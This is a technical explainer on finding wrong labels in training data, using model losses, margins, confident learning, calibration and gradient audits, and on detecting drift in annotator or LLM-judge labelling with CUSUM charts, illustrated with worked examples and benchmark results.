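Neighbour scores can also help identify boundary cases. Suppose a photograph labelled "dog" has 12 cats among its 20 nearest neighbours. If those neighbours have mixed neighbourhoods too, with scores around 0.5, the photograph lies where the two classes overlap, and its label may well be right. If instead all 20 neighbours are cats, and nearly all of their neighbours are too, the "dog" label is much more likely to be wrong.

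## Using a trained model to find doubtful labels

A classifier learns from every label in the dataset, whereas neighbour checks use only the labels near each input. When the label given to an example contradicts the classifier's prediction, the label may be wrong. Most teams train a classifier anyway, so this check can take little extra work. But the classifier also learns from the wrong labels, and with enough training it will reproduce nearly all of them.

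### Common patterns first, exceptions later

Suppose a dataset contains 100 nearly identical photographs of a truck, 90 labelled "truck" and 10 wrongly labelled "car". At the start of training, the model gives both classes a probability of 0.5. Under the usual training method, each example pushes the model towards its own label with a strength equal to the probability the model gives the other class. The 90 correct labels push with a total strength of 90 × 0.5 = 45, and the 10 wrong ones with 10 × 0.5 = 5. The model therefore moves towards "truck" for all 100 photographs, including the 10 labelled "car".

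When the probability of "truck" reaches 0.9, the 90 correct labels push it up with a strength of 90 × 0.1 = 9 and the ten wrong labels push it down with a strength of 10 × 0.9 = 9, so the two cancel out. From then on, the model can fit the labels better only by distinguishing the ten photographs from the other 90, using incidental details such as a shadow or a passer-by. A large neural network has enough parameters to do that. Researchers call this memorisation, and after it the model predicts the wrong labels with high confidence.

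A model is therefore most useful for finding wrong labels early in its training. Li and colleagues tested this on the noisiest version of the CIFAR-10N dataset, which contains the careless human labels described in the previous section. After two epochs (passes through the training data), the size of the model's error on each label separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUROC of 0.98. After 40 epochs, the model reproduced 99% of the wrong labels, and the AUROC had fallen to 0.76.

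### How to score a label

*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) describes most of these methods by three choices: how to measure the disagreement between a prediction and a label, how to combine measurements from different epochs, and whether to train the model on the examples being checked.

The most common measure of disagreement is the loss, which is also the quantity training is meant to reduce. If the model gives the label *y* a probability of *p*(*y*), the loss is −log *p*(*y*). With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and 2.30 for a probability of 0.1.

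The logit margin compares the label with its strongest competitor. A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then converts these scores into probabilities. If *z*ₖ is the logit of class *k*, the margin is

margin = (largest *z*ₖ among the other classes) − *z*_y

A positive margin means that the model gives another class a higher probability than the labeled class. The margin equals the logarithm of the ratio between these two probabilities, so it can be calculated from either logits or probabilities.

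The two measures can rank the same labels differently. In this invented example, the model spreads its probability over many classes for the first photograph and splits it between two classes for the second.

| Photograph | Probability of the label | Highest probability of another class | Loss | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred, label correct | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1.20 | −1.79 |
| Clear, label wrong | 0.35 | 0.60 | 1.05 | 0.54 |

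The correct label looks more suspicious than the wrong one when they are ranked by loss, because loss rises with any uncertainty about the label. Ranking by margin puts the wrong label first, since the model assigns much of its probability to one specific alternative.

Averaging over training reduces the effect of memorisation. The next table follows one car with the wrong label "truck" through four epochs.

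| Epoch | Probability of "car" | Probability of "truck" | Loss | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.30 | 2.20 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.61 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.11 | −2.20 |
| Averaged probabilities | 0.575 | 0.425 | 0.86 | 0.30 |

Anyone who looked only at the last epoch would trust this label. The average probability is still highest for "car", because it includes the epochs before the model memorised the photograph. The team has to save the predictions during training, since it can't recover them from the finished model.

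Another way to avoid memorisation is to check each label with a model that wasn't trained on it. To get these out-of-sample predictions, a program splits the data into, say, five parts and trains five models, each on four of the parts. Each model then predicts the labels in the part it wasn't trained on. In-sample predictions take much less compute because they come from a single model trained on all the data.

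### What the benchmark found

Pickler and colleagues compared 25 combinations of these choices in 17 scenarios, ten with photographs and seven with tables of data, such as heart measurements or sensor readings. Some wrong labels were random flips. In other cases, all the mislabelled examples of a class got the same wrong label, as when every mislabelled cat becomes a dog. Four of the photograph scenarios contained real errors by annotators or websites.

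Each method had to flag exactly as many labels as were wrong, and its score was the share of wrong labels it missed. Each missed error therefore meant one false alarm, so precision and recall were equal. Flagging labels at random would miss 80% of the errors if 20% of labels were wrong.

| Data and type of error | Share of labels wrong | Missed by loss at the last epoch | Missed by margin on averaged probabilities | Missed by the best method in that scenario |
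|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random flips | 20% | 9.0% | 7.2% | 7.1% |
| CIFAR-10, flips to one fixed class | 20% | 13.3% | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-100, flips to one fixed class | 20% | 49.3% | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| CIFAR-10N, combined human labels | 9% | 33.9% | 23.4% | 23.4% |
| CIFAR-10N, noisiest human labels | 40% | 15.8% | 12.6% | 12.6% |
| Clothing1M, clothing photographs from the web | 38% | 32.3% | 28.4% | 28.4% |
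| Food-101N, food photographs from the web | 19% | 43.8% | 35.1% | 33.1% |
| Heart measurements, random flips | 20% | 45.4% | 30.6% | 20.9% |
| Human movement, random flips | 20% | 33.9% | 8.3% | 3.9% |

Pickler and colleagues recommend the logit margin on averaged probabilities as the most reliable choice when the kind of error is unknown. It was best or joint best in only five of the 17 scenarios, but usually came close. On the movement data, however, it missed more than twice as many errors as the best method, so their description of it as near-optimal in all 17 is too generous. The best method there, which groups examples by how their loss changes during training, did badly elsewhere, missing 44% of the errors in the combined human labels.

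The margin on averaged probabilities improved most over the loss on CIFAR-100 with flips to one fixed class, where the margin missed less than a fifth of the errors and the loss missed about half. This fits the example of the invented photographs above. With 100 classes, the model is often unsure of correctly labelled images, and the loss on these can be as high as on an image where the model strongly favours one class other than the label.

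Out-of-sample predictions were rarely worth the extra training. On CIFAR-10 with labels flipped to one fixed class, averaging the margin over training missed 8.3% of the errors in-sample and 18.7% out-of-sample. Pickler and colleagues suggest this is because each out-of-sample model learns from less data, and because one model may be systematically more confident than another, so their scores aren't comparable. On three of the tabular datasets, the models had memorised many errors by the last epoch. On those datasets, the out-of-sample margin from a single epoch beat the in-sample one, but averaging the in-sample margin over training beat both.

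Real errors were harder to find than random flips. On CIFAR-10, the margin on averaged probabilities missed 5.7% of the errors when half of the labels were random flips, but 12.6% when people had mislabeled 40% of the images. With the combined human labels, a reviewer who checked 4,500 flagged labels in a set of 50,000 photographs would find about 3,450 errors and leave about 1,050 in the data. A real team also has to guess how many labels to check, because it doesn't know the number of errors in advance.

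### Confident learning

Confident learning is a widely used method that estimates how many labels are wrong as well as which ones. It usually starts from out-of-sample probabilities and works as follows:

1. For each class, average the probability that the model gives to that class over all items labelled with it. This average is the threshold of the class.
2. For each item, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold. If there are several, take the most probable. This is the item's confident class, and some items have none.
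3. Count the items for each combination of label and confident class. An item whose confident class differs from its label is a suspected error.
4. Scale the counts up so that each label's total matches the number of items that have it, including those without a confident class. The scaled counts estimate how many labels are wrong.

Suppose annotators have labelled eight chatbot replies as "safe" or "unsafe", and a model gives these probabilities.

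| Item | Label | Probability of "safe" | Probability of "unsafe" | Confident class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | safe | 0.9 | 0.1 | safe |
| 2 | safe | 0.8 | 0.2 | safe |
| 3 | safe | 0.9 | 0.1 | safe |
| 4 | safe | 0.2 | 0.8 | unsafe |
| 5 | unsafe | 0.1 | 0.9 | unsafe |
| 6 | unsafe | 0.3 | 0.7 | none |
| 7 | unsafe | 0.2 | 0.8 | unsafe |
| 8 | unsafe | 0.4 | 0.6 | none |

The threshold for "safe" is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.2)/4 = 0.70, and the threshold for "unsafe" is (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.6)/4 = 0.75. Only the fourth item has a confident class that differs from its label, so one of the four items labelled "safe" is a suspected error. Two of the four items labelled "unsafe" are counted, and both have a confident class that matches their label, so scaling the count up to four adds no errors. The estimate is one wrong label in eight, or 12.5%.

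The thresholds make the method more cautious than flagging every label that the model disagrees with. If the fourth item had a probability of 0.3 for "safe" and 0.7 for "unsafe", the model would still predict "unsafe", but 0.7 is below the threshold of 0.75, so confident learning would flag nothing.

The last step has several variants. One flags every suspected error from step 3. Another flags as many items for each pair of classes as the estimated number of errors, starting with those where the model most strongly prefers the other class. In the benchmark, the best variant missed 29.5% of the errors in the combined human labels of CIFAR-10N and 15.9% of those in the noisiest human labels. The margin on averaged probabilities missed 23.4% and 12.6%.

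Li and colleagues got better results from confident learning, with an AUROC between 0.967 and 0.998 on CIFAR-10 with random or human errors. They started from a network pretrained on a large collection of other photographs, while Pickler and colleagues used only the data they were checking. The better starting model probably explains much of the difference, although the two studies also measured success differently.

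### Rare classes and calibration

A model tends to be less sure of rare classes, so their labels look more suspicious even when they are correct. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) ranked the labels in a dataset of text messages, about 10% of them spam, by their margins during training. The five most suspicious messages were all labeled "spam", and three of them really were spam. Deleting correctly labeled spam would remove examples that a spam filter most needs.

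Calibration corrects a model's probabilities before anyone uses them to judge labels. A spam model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often messages are spam, so that about 70% of the messages to which it gives a 0.7 probability of spam are spam. Suppose an uncalibrated model gives some messages a probability of 0.3, but 70% of them are spam. Calibration replaces 0.3 with 0.7, so a "not spam" label on one of these messages then looks more doubtful than a "spam" label.

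A program learns the correction by comparing the model's probabilities with the labels of a separate set of examples. Chibane and colleagues tested two standard ways of doing this with four detection methods on 19 text and tabular datasets. The labels came from simple rules, such as marking a film review as positive if it contains the word "pleasant", and between 3% and 50% of the labels were wrong. For each method, the researchers deleted the most suspicious examples, trained a new classifier on the rest and measured its loss on clean test data.

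Calibration significantly lowered that loss for all four methods. It also stopped them from removing examples of rare classes faster than other examples, making the two rates about equal. The benefit appeared with a few dozen calibration examples and grew little after about 100. These results are for the final classifier, so they don't show how much calibration raises precision or recall in finding wrong labels. The researchers also chose how many examples to delete using clean validation data, which helps every method but which a team may not have.

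The calibration labels need to be correct, so a hundred carefully checked examples are probably more useful than a thousand ordinary ones. Chibane and colleagues found that when the calibration set had the same kinds of errors as the training data, the results were no worse than without calibration. But the detectors with noisy calibration did worse about as often as they did better, which is weak support for their view that calibration helps whatever the quality of its labels.

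### After the model has memorised the errors

When a team has a trained model and its training data but no record of the training, the loss is a poor guide for finding doubtful labels. Li and colleagues proposed the label-swap audit for this case, which uses the gradient of the loss on each training example. The gradient has one number for each model parameter, and each number describes how the loss would change if that parameter changed. Training uses these numbers to adjust the model.

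As the model fits a label, the whole gradient shrinks, but its direction still depends on both the photograph and the label. For example, the gradients (4, −1, 0) and (0.04, −0.01, 0) point in the same direction, although the second is 100 times smaller. The audit compares a simplified form of this direction:

1. Remove the signs from the gradient *g* and divide by the total, so that the numbers add up to 1. Both gradients above become (0.8, 0.2, 0). Li and colleagues call the result the gradient allocation: *q*ᵢ(*y*) = |*g*ᵢ(*y*)| / ‖*g*ᵢ(*y*)‖₁ for example *i* with label *y*.
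2. Average the allocations of all examples with the same label. This gives a typical allocation μ*c* for each class *c*.
3. Measure how much better the example fits its own label than any other class: *m*ᵢ(*y*) = cos(*q*ᵢ(*y*), μ*y*) − max over *c* ≠ *y* of cos(*q*ᵢ(*y*), μ*c*). The cosine is 1 when two allocations have the same pattern.
4. Find the closest other class, *a*, and recalculate the gradient as if *a* were the label. Flag the example if *m*ᵢ(*a*) is greater than *m*ᵢ(*y*).

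A photograph of a cat labelled "dog" activates the parts of the network that respond to cats, but its label produces the error signal for dogs. Its allocation might have a similarity of 0.70 to the average dog and 0.74 to the average cat, which gives the label "dog" a score of 0.70 − 0.74 = −0.04. With the label changed to "cat", the similarities might be 0.72 to the average dog and 0.90 to the average cat, a score of 0.90 − 0.72 = 0.18. Because "cat" scores higher, the audit flags the photograph and proposes "cat" as the correction.

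Li and colleagues tested this on the noisiest labels of CIFAR-10N after their models had memorised 99–100% of the errors. Across two types of network, the gradient allocation kept an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.96, while the loss and two scores based on gradient size fell to between 0.73 and 0.76. The audit flagged 72% of the wrong labels on one network and 61% on the other, and at least 97% of its flags were correct. Flagging labels that differed from the model's predictions found at most 1% of the errors, because by then the predictions matched nearly all the labels.

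The audit also estimates the share of wrong labels. If the true share is ρ, the audit flags a share of ρ × recall / precision. The true share in the sample was 39.4%, and on the first network the audit flagged 28.9%. Nearly all the flags were correct, but the audit missed some wrong labels, so 28.9% is best read as a minimum. A team can check a sample of the flags to see whether this holds for its own data.

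Across 11 sets of labels, confident learning separated wrong from right labels about as well as the audit, with an average AUROC of 0.969 compared with 0.958. However, it required training four more models, which took about 23 minutes on one GPU, while the audit took 14 seconds for 5,000 images. The audit is less necessary if a model was saved early in training. On the noisiest labels, the plain loss after two epochs had an AUROC of 0.980, compared with 0.965 for the audit on the finished model.

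The audit worked much worse on text. Its AUROC averaged 0.72 over nine combinations of language model and dataset, compared with 0.53 to 0.58 for the other scores that use only the finished model. On human labels for CIFAR-100, the audit found 54% of errors between unrelated classes but only 28% of errors between related ones, such as two kinds of tree.

Someone who can't share their data can still have it audited, because the test needs only a few numbers per example (24 if there are ten classes). A hospital could calculate these from its scans and send them to an outside auditor. The numbers do reveal a little about the images. When Li and colleagues tried to reconstruct photographs from them, they could pick the right one out of 1,000 candidates 0.67% of the time, compared with the 0.1% expected by chance.

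### A test against 400,000 reviewed documents

Few teams know how many errors a method misses on real data, because finding out requires checking every label. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* reports such a check of 400,000 scanned pages. Seven student volunteers spent about two years comparing each page with written criteria for its category, and the project lead reviewed every page they rejected or were unsure about. On a sample of 1,500 pages, the reviewers agreed with a kappa of 0.74.

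The review found about 10.5% of the labels wrong. Of all pages in the collection, 5.2% fit none of the 16 categories, 3.8% belong in a different category, and 1.5% fit more than one. The error rate varies from 1.5% for résumés to 31% for letters.

The audit then tested confident learning on the 40,000-page test set, where the review had found 11.8% of the labels wrong or uncertain. It used eleven models, each trained three times on the original training labels. No model was trained on the test pages, so the predictions were out-of-sample.

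Confident learning estimated that 2.0–6.0% of the test labels were wrong, depending on the model. With default settings, its flags had a precision of 40–57% and a recall of 10.5–22.8%, so it missed more than three quarters of the bad labels with every model. Flagging every page where the model disagreed with the label raised recall to 23.5–38.4%, with a precision of 38–53%.

The audit also ranked the pages by suspicion and looked at the top 4,719, which was the total number of wrong or unsure labels. Between 34.5% and 40.0% of these pages had bad labels, so the ranking missed at least 60% of the bad labels. Pickler and colleagues used the same measure. The ranking still found about three times as many bad labels as inspecting the same number of random pages would.

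Confident learning found the fewest bad labels when it used the most accurate model, LayoutLMv3. That model matched the test labels on 94.8% of pages, and confident learning found 10.5% of the bad labels with it. With AlexNet, a much older design that matched 89.3% of the labels, it found 17.8% of the bad ones.

The results by category, averaged over the models, suggest why.

| Category | Labels wrong or unsure | Labels flagged | Precision | Recall |
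|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 30.7% | 5.6% | 68.5% | 12.3% |
| Budget | 21.3% | 5.2% | 63.5% | 14.9% |
| Email | 11.1% | 0.8% | 68.9% | 5.1% |
| Presentation | 6.3% | 9.0% | 29.3% | 40.2% |
| Specification | 3.4% | 3.5% | 37.2% | 36.0% |
| Résumé | 1.5% | 1.6% | 39.1% | 32.0% |

Recall was lowest in the categories with many errors, where a team would most need it. The row for résumés also shows that the method can estimate the number of errors well without finding most of them. It flagged almost exactly as many résumés as had bad labels, but most of the flags were wrong.

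Confident learning found pages that fit no category about as rarely as it found pages with a clear correct category, so the many pages that fit no category don't explain why it found so few.

### Why models repeat consistent errors

A model trained on labels learns how often each kind of input receives each label. Suppose some memos have a printed letterhead, and annotators label a share of these "letter". If the model can't distinguish the memos that will get the wrong label from the rest, it learns that share as the probability of "letter". The table shows what happens if confident learning uses a threshold of 0.9 for both classes.

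| Share of these memos labelled "letter" | Probability of "memo" | Labels the model disagrees with | Labels confident learning flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | The wrong ones | The wrong ones |
| 30% | 0.70 | The wrong ones | None |
| 60% | 0.40 | The correct ones | None |
| 95% | 0.05 | The correct ones | The correct ones |

Random errors rarely cause this problem. If 30% of the memos were mislabeled, with the errors spread evenly over the other 15 categories, the model would give each wrong category a probability of only 0.02 and "memo" a much higher one. Li and colleagues found a similar difference on CIFAR-100. Confident learning had an AUROC of 0.967 when about 60% of the labels were wrong at random, but only 0.691 when about 40% were wrong and each class's errors all went to one similar class. The label-swap audit had an AUROC of 0.935 on those consistent errors.

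Out-of-sample predictions don't help with consistent errors. They stop a model from memorising a particular page's label, but the model still learns the same wrong convention from other pages. One class in the Clothing1M data has 149 correct labels and 1,185 wrong ones, and Pickler and colleagues found that most methods did no better than chance on it.

In the scanned documents, only about an eighth of memos are mislabelled "letter". A model that couldn't distinguish these from other memos would predict "memo" for all of them and so contradict every wrong label. The low recall suggests that mislabelled pages often share recognisable features. One such feature is an identification code, which lawyers had stamped on 92% of the pages. Pages with nearby code numbers tend to have the same label, and a classifier that used only the codes was 69% accurate. The audit found that models trained on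 the original labels relied on the codes mostly for pages with wrong labels.

The highest published accuracy on this test set is further evidence that the errors are predictable. LayoutLLM, a model designed for documents, matches 98.8% of the original labels, although the review found 10.8% of them wrong, not counting the unsure cases. The model therefore disagrees with at most 480 of the 40,000 labels, so it reproduces at least 89% of the 4,317 wrong ones. Such a model is almost useless for finding these errors, despite its high measured accuracy.

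A model that wasn't trained on the dataset's labels can't have learned their conventions, so the audit recommends including one as a comparison. But the model has to be good at the task. CLIP, the image network that the audit also used to search for duplicates, wasn't trained on the dataset's labels and matched only 43.7% of those in the test set. A team that flagged every disagreement would have to check more than half of the pages, and at most about a fifth of the flags could be right.

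Checking a random sample by hand gave a much better estimate of the number of errors than confident learning did. An earlier review of 1,000 random training pages from each category, which required 16,000 judgements, had found 8.1% of labels wrong, not counting pages that fit several categories. By the same definition, the full review found 9.0% of the training labels wrong, about one percentage point more. On the test set, confident learning found at most about half of the true share of wrong labels.

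## Watching for sudden changes in the labels

While labels are still arriving, a team can also compare recent labels with earlier ones. A sudden change may mean that an account has a new owner, that a provider has updated the language model doing the labelling, or that an annotator has started flipping labels. The labels may also have changed only because the team is sending out different items to be labelled.

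### What to track

The simplest thing to track is the share of each label in each batch, for the whole team and for each annotator. Suppose annotators usually label 5% of chatbot replies "unsafe". If one annotator's share jumps to 10%, something has changed, even if nobody yet knows which labels are wrong.

Tracking the share of each label won't reveal errors that cancel out. If an annotator labels 1,000 replies, 50 of them unsafe, and flips 25 labels in each direction, the share labeled unsafe stays at 5%. The team can detect the flips with a reference model, trained beforehand and then left unchanged so that it doesn't learn the new errors. If the model's predictions normally differ from 40 of 1,000 labels, they will now differ from nearly 90.

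Both figures are more useful when calculated for each batch than for all labels so far. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three native speakers of Setswana judged the sentiment of tweets in seven successive batches of 500. Their agreement, corrected for chance, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. Agreement across all seven batches was still 0.76, which is conventionally considered excellent. Harder tweets probably didn't cause the drop, since agreement hardly varied with a tweet's length or with how clearly it was in Setswana.

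The cause is less clear. Abdulmumin and colleagues suspect that two annotators had begun labeling without much attention, because their runs of identical labels grew from an average of 1.4–1.5 labels during training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. But careful annotators produce runs too. If tweets arrive in random order and label *k* has a share *s*ₖ, the average run length is 1/(1 − Σ*s*ₖ²). The label shares in the final dataset give an average of 1.6, which would rise if the most common label became more common.

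Agreement depended most on timing. It was 0.98 for tweets that all three people labelled within a minute and 0.65 for tweets they labelled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people working at the same time share a context and have similar energy levels. The labellers may also have sat together and discussed the tweets, in which case the early agreement was too high to be a fair baseline.

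Labelling can also change within a single session. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) found nine annotators in CIFAR-10H, a collection of human labels for photographs, who had passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions. Some of those falls may be due to chance. Among 1,000 annotators with a constant accuracy of 90% who each label 100 images in each half, about seven would show such a fall.

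### Testing one batch

If the usual share of a label is *p*₀, a batch of *n* items should contain about *np*₀ of them. To judge whether a count *x* is unusual, divide its distance from that number by the standard deviation:

*z* = (*x* − *np*₀) / √(*np*₀(1 − *p*₀))

If 5% of labels are usually "unsafe", a batch of 1,000 should contain about 50 of them, with a standard deviation of √47.5 = 6.89. A batch with 75 is (75 − 50)/6.89 = 3.6 standard deviations above the expected count. If nothing had changed, only about one batch in 2,400 would contain 75 or more.

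The formula is unreliable for small counts. An annotator who labels 60 replies a week should use "unsafe" about three times, and seven uses is 2.4 standard deviations above that. The bell curve puts the probability of seven or more uses at 0.9%, but an exact binomial calculation gives 3%. The formula also assumes that the items are independent. Thirty near-duplicates in one batch will mostly get the same label, which makes large deviations more common than the formula predicts.

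Some teams inspect part of each batch instead. *MultiWorldBench* (2026), which had annotators judge videos, checked a random 20% of each batch and gave the whole batch to a different annotator if more than 10% of the checked labels were wrong. This measures errors directly, but it is less reliable for small batches. In a batch of 100, only 20 labels would be checked and three or more would have to be wrong for the batch to be rejected, so an annotator with a 15% error rate would still pass 40% of the time. In a batch of 1,000, the same annotator would pass only about 3% of the time.

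### The CUSUM chart

A batch test starts afresh each time, so a rise too small to stand out in any one batch can continue for months. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart carries the evidence forward from one label to the next. The team chooses a share worth detecting, *p*₁, and gives each label a weight *w*, which compares how likely that label is under *p*₁ and under *p*₀:

- *w* = ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) if the label is "unsafe"
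- *w* = ln((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)) if it is "safe"

The score starts at zero, and each new label updates it:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *w*ₜ)

The alarm goes off when the score reaches a threshold, such as ln(1000) = 6.91.

For a rise from 5% to 10%, each "unsafe" label adds 0.693 to the score and each "safe" label subtracts 0.054, so one "unsafe" label outweighs about 12 "safe" ones. At the usual rate, 19 "safe" labels arrive for every "unsafe" one, so the score keeps falling back to zero. At the new rate, only nine arrive for every "unsafe" one, so the score climbs. Without the reset at zero, the score would fall far below zero during a long quiet period, and it would have to climb back after a later rise, delaying the alarm.

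After the change, the score rises on average by

*D* = *p*₁ ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) + (1 − *p*₁) ln((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀))

per label. This quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) gives the approximate delay as the threshold divided by *D*. For a rise from 5% to 10%, *D* is 0.0207, so the delay is 6.91/0.0207, or about 330 labels.

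| Share rises from 5% to | *D* | Approximate labels until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.140 | 50 |
| 10% | 0.0207 | 330 |
| 8% | 0.0081 | 860 |
| 7% | 0.0038 | 1,800 |
| 6% | 0.00099 | 7,000 |

If an annotator labels 200 replies a week, a rise to 10% would trigger the alarm in less than two weeks, while a rise to 6% would take about 35 weeks. For small changes, *D* is close to (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²/(2*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)), so the delay is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the change. Halving the change halves both the weight of each label and the excess of "unsafe" labels, so each label provides about a quarter as much evidence.

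A better formula wouldn't remove this limit. When both shares are known, no other method has a shorter worst-case delay at the same rate of false alarms, according to a 1986 result cited in *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions*.

Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays detection. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives a lower bound on the average time to a false alarm, equal to the exponential of the threshold. With a threshold of ln(1000), the chart would run for at least 1,000 labels on average before a false alarm. The bound is very cautious here, because the chart for a rise to 10% would average more than 50,000 labels. A team can find a more suitable threshold by simulating the chart at its usual label share.

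The delays in the table apply only if the team tuned the chart to the change that happened. If it tuned the chart to 10% and the share rises only to 6%, the score still falls by 0.009 per label on average, so the alarm goes off only by chance. The score rises on average only when the share exceeds about 7.2%. Running one chart for large changes and another for small ones takes almost no extra effort.

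A fall in the rate of "unsafe" labels needs its own chart, since an attacker may want unsafe replies to pass as safe. Falls are harder to detect when the label is already rare. On a chart tuned to detect a fall from 5% to 2.5%, each "safe" label adds only 0.026 to the running total. Even if "unsafe" labels stopped entirely, the chart would take 266 labels to raise an alarm.

*Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (Butt, 2026) applies the same chart to Bitcoin-OTC, a marketplace where traders rate one another. About 90% of the ratings are positive, and the chart is set to detect traders whose positive share has dropped to 70%, with a threshold of 3. Each negative rating adds 1.10, so three in a row trigger the alarm. But half of the traders have received at most two ratings, which can add up to only 2.2, below the threshold. In simulated attacks, between 19%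 and 59% of the dishonest traders had enough ratings for the chart to work. For the same reason, the chart can't flag an annotator who labels only a few items and leaves.

### Three causes of the same alarm

A rise in "unsafe" labels can come from a change in the inputs, the instructions or the labelling. For example, users may have started asking about weapons, the guidelines may now list medical advice as unsafe, or an annotator may have begun clicking carelessly. The label shares alone look the same in all three cases, but three comparisons can tell them apart.

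| Comparison | The inputs changed | The instructions changed | One annotator changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other annotators' label shares | Change too | Change too | Stay the same |
| Share predicted by the unchanged reference model | Changes | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| New labels for old items | Stay the same | Change for everyone | Change for that annotator |

The comparison with other annotators works only if the team assigns items at random. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked examples of a rhetorical device in research papers as annoying or not. One of them chose "annoying" for 5.6% of recent examples in one batch and 10.0% in the next, which was labelled on a different day. The examples came in random order and the other annotator's rate stayed level after an early period, so the first annotator's standard probably changed.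 Eighty hidden repeats were too few to confirm this. That annotator changed two labels to "annoying" and none away from it, but a rise of 4.4 points would have changed only three or four labels even if every repeat had been labelled once in each batch.

Several annotators can also start labeling differently at the same time without new instructions, for example if they all use a chatbot that was just updated. The instruction version stored with each label then shows that the instructions did not change.

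#### Comparing labels with predictions

A reference model can be used to estimate how many "unsafe" labels a batch should have, given its inputs. If the model gives reply *i* a probability *p*ᵢ of being unsafe, the expected number is the sum of the *p*ᵢ and the variance is the sum of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ). Suppose a usual batch of 1,000 has 80 replies with a probability of 0.4 and 920 with a probability of 0.02. The expected number of "unsafe" labels is then about 50. If the batch with 75 such labels has 150 replies in the riskier group, the expected number is 150 × 0.4 + 850 × 0.02 = 77, so the change in inputs accounts for the whole rise. If it has the usual 80, the count is 4.0 standard deviations too high, and the labelling or the instructions must have changed.

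Hospitals have the same problem when they monitor surgeons, because a surgeon who takes sicker patients will have more deaths. A risk-adjusted CUSUM chart accounts for each patient's predicted risk. For labels, the chart can detect a change that multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by *R*. The weight is ln(*R*/(1 − *p*ᵢ + *Rp*ᵢ)) for an "unsafe" label and ln(1/(1 − *p*ᵢ + *Rp*ᵢ)) for a "safe" one. With *R* = 2, an "unsafe" label adds 0.68 if the model gave that label a probability of 0.01, and 0.29 if the probability was 0.5.

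Even with the adjustment, changes in the inputs can still affect the chart. Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, examined more than 100,000 scenarios based on heart-surgery data and found more false alarms when the average risk was lower. A team whose inputs change a lot should therefore recalculate its threshold. The predictions must also be calibrated, and they may be wrong for kinds of input absent from the model's training data.

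#### Labelling old items again

Showing annotators old items again keeps the inputs the same, but the choice of items can create a false change. Suppose an annotator always mislabels 2% of replies at random, and 5% of replies are unsafe. The team picks 100 replies that this annotator once labelled "unsafe" and 100 labelled "safe". About 28 of the old "unsafe" labels were mistakes, and the annotator will probably correct nearly all of them. Across all 200 replies, the number of "unsafe" labels will fall from 100 to about 73, even though the annotator hasn't changed.

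Donoghue and Sgammato (*Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, 2025) studied this problem in exam marking, where testing companies have old answers marked again to see whether standards have changed. In their simulations, the usual comparison of old and new totals was unreliable when the answers had been chosen by their old marks. The method that worked was to group the answers by original mark and compare each group's new marks with the second marks that other answers with the same original mark had received at the time. For labels, it is simpler to choose the old items at random, though a rare class then needs a large sample.

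Repeated items are especially useful when the annotator is a language model, which doesn't remember earlier sessions. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) addresses models that score the output of other AI systems. When the scores fall, either the system has become worse or the scoring model has changed. Li keeps a fixed set of items with human scores and has the current scoring model score one of them at regular intervals. Since the items and human scores don't change, any shift in the gap between the human and model scores must come from the scoring model.

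Li tested this with a real switch from one version of Google's Gemini to another, which moved average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 50 fixed items and one check for every 20 new items, the method detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs. With 200 fixed items and a check every five items, it detected the switch in all 60 runs on the same data and in 50 of 60 on a second dataset. A stricter scoring prompt was harder to diagnose because it also lowered the scores of new items, which set off the alarm meant to detect a worse system. Li's rule attributes the change to the scoring model if the alarm for the fixed items goes off before the other alarm, or no more than a set number of items after it. With a limit of 300 items, the rule was right in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and in all 120 on the other.

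### Detecting a change from the inputs alone

*Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (Evans and G'Sell, 2021) presents a CUSUM method for inputs that have no labels yet. The method assumes label shift, meaning that the share of each class changes but the inputs within each class look the same as before. In the paper's example of a dengue fever outbreak, more patients have the disease, but its symptoms are the same.

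Under this assumption, a classifier's output is enough to calculate the likelihood ratio for each input. If *A*(*x*) is the probability that the classifier gives to "unsafe", the ratio is

λ(*x*) = [*p*₁/*p*₀ − (1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)] × *A*(*x*) + (1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)

The chart adds ln λ(*x*) for each input and resets at zero as before. For a rise from 5% to 10%, λ(*x*) is 1.053 × *A*(*x*) + 0.947. A reply with an *A*(*x*) of 0.9 adds 0.64, and one with an *A*(*x*) of 0.02 subtracts 0.03. If the true class is known, *A*(*x*) is 1 or 0 and the weights are the same as in the ordinary chart.

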